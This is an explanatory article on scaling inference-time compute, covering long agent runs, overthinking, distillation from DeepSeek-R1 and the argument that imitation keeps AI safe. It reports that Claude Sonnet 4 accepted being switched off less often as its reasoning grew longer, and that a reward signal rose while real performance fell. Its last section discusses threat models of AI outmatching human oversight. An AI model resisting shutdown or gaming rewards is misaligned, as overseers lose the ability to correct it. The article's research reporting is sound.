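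The evidence is less direct for the strongest models, because companies don't publish how much compute they use per training task. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. Most training tasks probably weren't that long, but outsiders can't check.

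The Navier–Stokes run almost certainly went beyond its model's training budget. OpenAI had been training the model for only about four days when the run started, so training probably didn't include tasks that each took 88 hours and billions of tokens. The proof suggests that computation remained useful well past $N$, but one success doesn't show how quickly performance improves with more computation or where it stops improving.

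Larger budgets don't replace training altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 ($10^{1.4}$) times as much inference compute, compared with about 15 times as much in Jones's Hex experiments.

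### Twelve hours on one task

The most detailed measurements of long runs come from *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. According to the team's records, human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each task. An agent can test its work any number of times in its own workspace, and can also submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback.

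The researchers ran five models three times on each task for 12 hours. They extended some runs to 28 hours on 80 tasks and to 72 hours on 18, for about 38,000 hours in total. Averaged over tasks, the best score so far after $t$ hours followed a log-sigmoid curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the score that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half of that score, and $\beta$ determines how steeply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, setting $S_{\max}=55$, $t_{\text{mid}}=0.82$ hours and $\beta=1$ reproduces the published averages closely:

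| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

The model got about three quarters of its final score in the first two hours. If the same curve continued, another 60 hours would add only about 3 points.

The researchers explain the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task makes other parts easier. If $x$ is the share solved so far, progress is then proportional to both $x$ and the share that remains:

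$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again at the end because little is left to solve. The logarithm comes from the assumption that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed.

The fit is extremely close, with $R^2$ of at least 0.997 for every model over 12 hours (1 would be perfect). But this is only weak evidence for the explanation. The curves average the best score so far over many tasks, so they are smooth and can only rise. Three other S-shaped formulas fit them almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Curves for single tasks look quite different, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

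A more useful experiment for judging search compared two ways of using 12 hours. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts averaged 36.1. The weights and total time were the same, so the difference came from keeping files, feedback and earlier reasoning, which repeated sampling discards.

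In one run, GPT-5.5's task was to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. The agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its model of the two colliding objects was the weakest part. It spent an hour on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 over 17 submissions. The total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run.

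Later models also learned faster within a run. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. *EdgeBench* estimates that the gain doubles about every three months, which can't continue indefinitely because the scale ends at 100. Since each model had the same two hours, the improvement between models came from new weights rather than more time.

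### How people and agents improve with time

*EdgeBench* doesn't give human scores hour by hour, so its curves can't show whether people would overtake the agents. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made that kind of comparison in its 2024 study RE-Bench, in which agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning research problems. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) still cites that study for the view that agents' gains usually shrink sooner than people's as spending grows, but adds that this could change.

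Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives a reason to read such curves carefully. A person needs about twice as long for a task that is twice as long, which isn't a special benefit of thinking more. An agent likewise needs more tokens just to carry out a longer task. Redwood Research expects a given model's token use to grow in proportion to task length at first. Beyond some length, it expects the model to need more and more extra computation for each further gain.

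AISI's measurements are consistent with this. It estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. The limit grew 20-fold for tasks that take a person only about 7 times as long, though the agents' actual token use may have grown by less.

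But the newer models gain more from extra tokens, which suggests that the disadvantage is shrinking. For models released over the past year, task length grew about 60% faster with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

The comparison also depends on the unit, and METR points out that both sides' spending has to be measured in the same one, such as dollars. If the unit is days, no group of mathematicians could have matched the Navier–Stokes run, because nobody can make 10,000 copies of a good mathematician for four days. But a few million dollars would pay a small team for several years, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had already made substantial progress, with AI help, in less than a year.

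## Stock picking and other tasks where longer reasoning brings little or does harm

Unlike a proof, which a proof checker can accept or reject as soon as the agents have written it, a stock pick takes days or months to succeed or fail, and the result depends heavily on luck. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps with this kind of decision.

The experiment used three fairly small models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 heavily traded US stocks on their expected performance over the next five days. A fixed rule then bought the ten highest-scoring stocks and bet against the ten lowest, with a 0.1% charge on every trade. The models received either price and trading data, news articles, or the same articles with names and dates removed, since a model may have memorized what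 happened to a company in 2024. Within each comparison, only the reasoning effort changed. Counting repeated runs, the models made 808,800 predictions.

Raising reasoning from the lowest setting to the next one up did not reliably improve returns after trading costs in any of nine comparisons, which covered three models with three kinds of input each. Six of the estimates were positive and three negative, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The researchers also tested DeepSeek at high and maximum effort. When they ran it three times on 48 of the days, maximum effort did not reliably beat no reasoning with any input. With the masked news, low effort made returns about 0.09 percentage points a day worse than no reasoning. All three runs on those 48 days showed a loss, but the estimate for the same comparison over the whole year was slightly positive.

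This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it may seem. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.0025 percentage points a day, or about 0.6 a year, worthwhile. But daily returns are so noisy that the nine comparisons could reliably detect only gains equivalent to 16 to 48 percentage points a year. The GPT results also provide almost no evidence about long reasoning, because the token totals imply that GPT wrote only about 90 tokens of reasoning at low effort for each task of scoring 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 when it reasoned.

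### Choosing the luckiest strategy

Search needs an evaluator whose scores track the real quality of the candidates. Suppose quality varies among $n$ candidates with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the evaluator's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with it. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the candidate with the highest score improves on a random choice by an average of

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

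where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000.

Suppose a model writes 100 trading strategies whose true annual returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It tests each on a year of past prices, where luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between the test result and the true return is only about 0.13. The winning strategy will look about 38 points better than average, but its true advantage will be about 0.7 points. A perfect evaluator would have found a strategy 5 points better than average. With 10,000 strategies, the winner's apparent advantage grows to 58 points, but its true advantage grows only to about 1 point.

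A model reasoning through a long chain of thought also has to judge its own proposals, though Chen and Wang's models did not choose among tested strategies. The price data and the articles don't show which of two plausible arguments about a stock is right.

Newer and larger models show a similarly mixed pattern. *Quant-Arena* (2026) tested nine models on designing trading strategies, and six did best at an effort level below their highest. Opus scored 44.3 at medium effort and 41.4 at maximum, and Gemini fell from 43.0 to 35.4. But Astra rose from 43.7 at high effort to 51.3 at a higher setting, where it added a filter that kept its strategy in cash on most days. The test included only 38 runs across all models and effort levels, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

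### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

Models do worse on some tasks with clear answers when they reason longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built several such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They tested the effect of reasoning length by asking for a larger or smaller budget, and also by sampling five answers to each question and comparing those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

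| Task | Effect of longer reasoning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, DeepSeek-R1 from 70% to 30% in the hardest version | The models kept returning to the irrelevant details |
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved | The same |
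| Predict students' grades from their habits | Errors grew for several models | Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress |
| Solve logic-grid puzzles | The longest answers were less accurate | The models tested too many hypotheses and doubted correct deductions |

Familiar wording also misled the models. One question mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

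The comparison of short and long answers doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may write more on problems it would get wrong anyway. Several models improved on the logic puzzles when the researchers gave them a larger budget. The counting results for Opus 4 are stronger evidence, since its accuracy fell under both methods. But Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

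More reasoning can also change a model's answers about itself. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning got longer, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

Nobody seems to have rerun these tasks on 2026 models. On related tests, extra reasoning more often fails to help the newer models than harms their results. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at all four thinking depths. Switching to the more expensive Pro version raised the score to 63.1%, but answers took nearly seven times as long as at the lightest setting.

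*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated such losses in six open models from 2025 by sampling 16 answers at regular points in their reasoning. Final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Part of that drop is probably a statistical artefact. An accuracy of 50% measured from 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 points, so the highest of many readings will usually exceed the last one even if true accuracy hasn't fallen.

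### Small errors in long solutions

Longer problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models simple tasks such as adding $n$ numbers or finding the item at a given place in a list. The models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and all had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

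$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate on the smallest problems, $p_\infty$ is the floor the success rate approaches (such as 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no question), and $\nu$ sets how fast the rate falls. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

Independent errors would produce such a curve because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as in the earlier ten-step example. The measured values of $\nu$ would then mean that the smallest model gets about one number in 27 wrong and the largest about one in 364. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6.

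The larger models did not use tokens more efficiently. Doubling the length of the list in the lookup task made correct answers 43% to 48% longer, and no model size had a clear advantage. Each token from the largest model takes roughly 47 times as much computation as one from the smallest, so a correct answer from the largest takes far more computation. Laber and colleagues tested only one family of models, and its members started from different base models.

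Accumulating errors probably also explain much of a famous result from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to reason less, although most were well below their token limits.

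Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were partly at fault. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks need some 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 in most of the tests. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle also had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves, several usually succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their success rates precisely.

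These objections don't explain all the failures. The final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and models were already failing at around that size. Lawsen suggests the models chose to stop early. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead found that the collapse fits well with small random errors adding up over many moves. This would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help them in Apple's test, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out. But it doesn't explain the failures on smaller river-crossing puzzles well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one that takes just 11 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect it had seen few examples in training.

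In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models without tools still failed on long chains of exact steps. Letting them write and run code largely prevented these failures.

### Why extra computation fails

The remedy depends on the cause. If small errors accumulate, longer unchecked reasoning adds steps that can go wrong. A model can instead check each step or leave the exact work to a program.

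A model has to get missing information from outside. In the grades task, 16 examples of real students kept Opus 4 focused on study hours at every reasoning budget. Without them, it had only its assumptions about students, and more reasoning led it away from the sensible ones.

An evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers is a harder problem, because more search gives it more chances to accept one. This happens when weak tests pass wrong programs, and in the counting tasks, where the evaluator is the model's own judgment of what is relevant. It may also explain why beam search, which keeps the $N$ most promising partial answers at each step, did poorly in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply once $N$ exceeded 2. If the search ranks partial answers by the model's own probabilities, widening it may turn up answers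 that are probable according to the model but wrong.

Stock picking involves missing information, and there is no good way to evaluate a pick until the results are in. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them. Combining matters here because it can help even when nobody can tell which attempt is best.

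### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of this explanation. Nobody can check a forecast before the event, so generating many forecasts and picking one should help little. Looking up more information or averaging the forecasts should help.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For $k$ forecasts with average $\bar p$,

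$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(p_i-o)^2-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The average forecast therefore scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, by exactly their variance. If three forecasts are 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their scores average 0.117, while the average forecast scores 0.09. But, as with voting, averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share.

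More reasoning effort improves forecasts up to a point. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays real events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose, then stopped improving at the highest setting. It also made many more tool calls at high effort, so the gain may have come from extra information rather than longer reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) had GPT-5.4 break each question into parts and search for evidence on each. On 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this method beat the market's own probabilities, and it beat a simpler search-and-think method at three effort levels. Its advantage over the simpler method was largest at low effort, so the better procedure seems to have replaced some of the reasoning.

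The best systems now forecast about as well as experts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that such systems may largely copy market prices. It reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but copying would undermine any claim that the AI's reasoning produced the accuracy.

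*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters competed directly against AI bots. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still each outscored every individual bot.

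Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points, since the average of the members' forecasts beats the average member but not necessarily the best ones. After an earlier tournament, Metaculus surveyed bot makers and concluded that scaffolds mattered much more than other choices once everyone used frontier models.

Some developers say they already beat the markets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting one founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but allows that the stock-market result could be luck. Unlike the models in Chen and Wang's test, these systems gather information and follow long research procedures, so the founders' results and Chen and Wang's could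 both be right. But founders with losing systems have less reason to talk about them, and picking the best trading records after the fact favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of 100 backtests does.

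## DeepSeek-R1: distilling long reasoning into smaller models

Even where long reasoning helps, a model has to do it again for every new question. Distillation can store some of the result in a model's weights, as AlphaGo Zero did with its tree searches. The best-documented example in language models is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek used reasoning texts from an unfinished version of R1 to train both R1 itself and much smaller models.

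### From R1-Zero to R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict web pages and e-books. They then trained it in stages:

1. The base model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming and other fields with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the requested format. After 10,400 training steps, the result was R1-Zero.
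2. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The team took thousands of its correct solutions, rewrote them in a conversational style and trained the base model on them.
3. This model went through reinforcement learning too, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. It then answered a large set of questions several times each. The team kept only correct answers and dropped texts that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
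5. They trained the base model afresh on all 800,000 texts and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

In the reinforcement learning, each attempt's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one succeeds, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

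The scores after each stage show what the readable texts cost and what they gained:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 |
| After step 2 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 |
| After step 3 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 |
| After training on the 800,000 texts | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 |

Step 2 lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. R1 never matched R1-Zero's score on the Chinese olympiad. That is only one contest, but the result fits their suggestion that human habits of thought may limit the potential of R1-Zero's unedited reasoning.

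R1-Zero had no human solutions to copy during reinforcement learning, but its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model hadn't learned only from human writing. R1's final Codeforces rating was higher than that of 96.3% of human participants, but far below the best.

### A student with 32 billion parameters

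The 800,000 texts averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Guo and colleagues used them to train six open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. These students learned only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, the team gave a model with 32 billion parameters more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead:

| Model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
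|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Trained on R1's texts | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model already sometimes writes. The student instead learned from hundreds of thousands of successful solutions, including the checks and changes of direction that led to them.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. At $2 per GPU hour, training R1-Zero cost $202,000, creating the texts cost $10,000, and training R1 cost another $82,000, not counting the base model. Distillation is cheap only once a good teacher exists. The student still scored 7 points below R1 on AIME, and Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

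These scores are now out of date. According to Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026), a model with 8.8 billion parameters scored 88.3% on AIME 2025, where R1 had averaged 75%. The company webAI trained it on reasoning texts and then with reinforcement learning. The problems had been public for well over a year, so some of the score may come from memorization. Small models remain much weaker at full proofs. In Cline's tests on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters only matched the median contestant.

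### Distilling the habit or the conclusion

The smaller models distilled from R1 also learned to reason at length, so each answer still takes thousands of tokens. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while the 32-billion-parameter distilled model uses all of its parameters. That model therefore needs less memory than R1, but only about 14% less computation per token. The smallest distilled model uses far less computation, but it scored only 28.9% on AIME 2024.

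Recent small models can use even more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that this model scored 18 points higher than its predecessor on a broad index of tasks, but used about 150,000 output tokens per task, up from 37,000. Developers can train models to use fewer tokens, as with the default version of webAI's model, which went through an extra stage that rewarded shorter reasoning.

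Training a language model on its own successful reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was inspired by expert iteration. Given about ten worked examples, the model wrote a short line of reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it and repeated the process with the improved model.

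On its own, this loop stops when the model can't solve any new questions, because the model learns nothing from its failures. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed this hint from the training example, so that it read as if the model had found the answer unaided.

On a test of common sense with five choices per question, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% with the method, compared with 60% when it was trained to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%, and people score 89%.

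Context distillation, by contrast, trains a model to give the conclusion without the reasoning. In the version Snell describes, a model gets detailed instructions, reasons on a scratch-pad and reaches an answer. The same model is then trained to give that answer immediately, from a much shorter instruction. Snell's example is adding eight-digit numbers. If the scratch-pad took 1,000 tokens and the answer takes 10, later answers need about a hundredth as many output tokens.

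The saving is limited because the model must now do the whole calculation within its fixed number of layers. The 12.5-point gap in the common-sense test suggests that even fairly short reasoning can be hard to replace, just as search was hard to replace in AlphaGo Zero.

### Learning from its own votes

A model can also distil the result of a majority vote among its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 64 solutions to a test question, and reinforcement learning rewards those that reach the most common final answer. Nobody supplies the correct answer, but the model's weights change, so this is training on the test questions rather than search with a fixed model.

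A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. More surprisingly, the trained models became more accurate than the votes they had started from. On one set of contest problems, a smaller model's single answers after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than a vote among 16 of its answers had been before training.

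It's hard to see how this could happen if the model learned each question separately. Suppose training doubles the odds of the most common answer in every round. If that answer has share $m$, its next share is

$$m'=\frac{2m}{1+m}$$

If a wrong answer starts with 40% and the correct one with 30%, the shares develop like this:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
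| Correct answer | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% |

If the correct answer is the most common at the start, it becomes more common in the same way. So on any single question, this process can only widen the lead of the answer that won the first vote.

The model can beat the original vote only if what it learns on some questions carries over to others. For example, it might learn to apply a technique reliably on questions where its votes are right. That could raise the correct answer's share on a harder question from 30% to 45%, enough to win the next vote. Zuo and colleagues recomputed the votes throughout training and found that they became more accurate. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, as expected if learning carries over between questions.

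In their own explanation, they put more weight on what they call lucky hits. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers were so varied that most differed from the wrong label and correctly received no reward. However, every positive reward on a mislabelled question still goes to a wrong answer. Varied errors probably help mainly because no wrong answer leads the vote by much, so progress on other questions can overturn its lead.

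Some of the gain may also have come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's answers averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

The method barely helped the mathematics models on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and the larger model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. With so few options, wrong answers can't vary much, and voting can't supply facts the model lacks.

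Later work has focused on keeping the model from reinforcing its own errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle shown in the table above, and uses external tools to check answers so that a wrong answer can lose its reward even if it is popular. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, which helps against noisy votes but not when the model is confidently wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, especially on complex tasks. In November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

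### Reasoning as training data for the next model

Gwern argued that each problem o1 solves can help train its successor. If so, much of the point of such a model is to produce training data rather than to serve customers. On this view, a company should run most of its search inside its own data centres, train a better model on the results, and sell smaller models that need little search. The public might never see the most expensive models. Gwern also acknowledged that this kind of training might work only once unless the skills transferred to other fields.

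DeepSeek's account supports part of this. After retraining on the 800,000 texts, the base model scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly better than the 74.0% scored by the model that had written the reasoning. The difference is only about one problem in 30, and the new training data also included other material. Creating the texts cost about 3% of the $294,000 that DeepSeek lists for the whole process.

But this was only one round of the loop, so it doesn't show that the gains keep building up as they did in Go. DeepSeek also tried a method closer to AlphaGo's, a tree search over parts of an answer guided by a value model. The search could improve answers when the value model was trained beforehand, but Guo and colleagues could not get the model to keep improving through its own searches. A text has far more possible continuations than a game has moves, and they found it hard to train a value model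 that could judge unfinished answers.

OpenAI clearly regards reasoning texts as valuable. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes how the company protects its models' exact reasoning from outsiders who want to extract the models' capabilities. OpenAI very likely uses that reasoning itself, but guarding it from rivals doesn't show how much it contributes to the company's next models. Companies have also kept selling long reasoning to customers, which fits less well with Gwern's picture.

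### What distillation loses or copies

Training a student on a teacher's successful answers favours the methods the teacher uses most often. An unusual but correct method may never appear among the samples, which leaves the student with fewer alternatives when the usual method fails. Few studies have measured this loss directly in distilled models. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports a related problem, that STaR-style training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

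A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of a set of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. A filter that checks only the answers keeps all the sound reasoning and a fifth of the guesses, so one in six of the training texts contains bad reasoning.

Without a check on the answers, a student model may learn little more than its teacher's style. Snell describes models trained to imitate ChatGPT. At first, people rated these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time. More imitation data didn't close the remaining gap, and the models' factual knowledge began to get worse.

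R1's most reliable rewards came from fields where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to check. For open-ended requests, it used reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. In one experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

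Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that, by September 2025, researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding. DeepSeek later extended them to written proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2.

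## The safety argument that imitation keeps AI near human level

Some people find it reassuring that a model learns by imitating humans. If it learned everything by copying people, it should be about as capable as they are and behave much as they do, and societies have long experience of keeping people in check. How much search weakens this argument depends on whether it relies on the model's abilities or its behaviour.

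### The argument and its defenders

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A model that imitates people well has roughly their abilities.
2. It also acts roughly as they would, so it hardly ever does things that people hardly ever do.
3. Existing safeguards, such as audits, locks, courts and suspicious colleagues, can cope with agents of human ability who act in human ways.
4. Such a model is therefore unlikely to outmatch human oversight.

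Each of the first two premises limits the harm if the other is wrong. A model that turned out more capable than expected would still behave like a person, and a model that behaved badly would have only human abilities.

The main defence is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which relies mostly on behaviour. No human has ever killed everyone, so a system that did would be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter also answer six published objections, most of which describe how some part of the imitator might take control of its behaviour and use it for other ends.

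One objection, attributed to Krueger, is that ideal planning may be simpler to represent than people's muddled planning, so a network might learn to imitate people by running an excellent planner. But an excellent planner would make different choices from a person, so the training data would count against it. Suppose an accurate model of the person assigns 50% probability to each choice the person actually made, and the planner assigns 45%. After 1,000 choices, the data favour the accurate model by about $10^{46}$ to 1.

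The data can't distinguish between two models of a person that agree in every recorded situation and differ only in new ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to handle this problem. It considers several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. If one model gives actions A and B 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes A 50% of the time, takes B 40% of the time and asks the other 10%. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded, and that the questions quickly become rare. However, the method takes far too much computation to run as described, and ordinary language models don't work this way.

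Critics also object that no person has ever had the power to kill everyone, so history is weak evidence of what someone with that power would do. A defender can answer that almost nobody would want everyone dead, and that many imitators would restrain one another. That seems right about extinction, but people have often tried to seize power over others. The second premise also depends on the first, because the human record is evidence about agents with human abilities and becomes less relevant as a system's abilities grow.

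*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes the first premise. A language model imitates almost all written sources rather than one person. It can use tools, run searches like AlphaGo's, and exchange information between millions of copies much faster than people can talk. Even if each copy were only as capable as a person, the group might be more capable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a model can predict people who don't exist yet, such as a better scientist than anyone now living. It could therefore surpass everyone in its training data, though not what some conceivable human could do.

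### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a different objection, which applies even if pure imitation is safe. He thinks useful systems won't stay purely imitative because that would limit their capabilities too much.

People who take on an unfamiliar problem keep learning for months. A language model can learn from the text in front of it, but Byrnes thinks this only captures what people work out in seconds, not what they learn over weeks. For example, developers could train AlphaZero by self-play up to an Elo of 2500, about grandmaster level, then stop and train a second network on the whole series of AlphaZero's versions, from beginner to grandmaster. Byrnes is confident that the second network couldn't continue the series to 3500 with its weights fixed and no self-play. Copying the process by which a player improves is much harder than copying the player at one stage.

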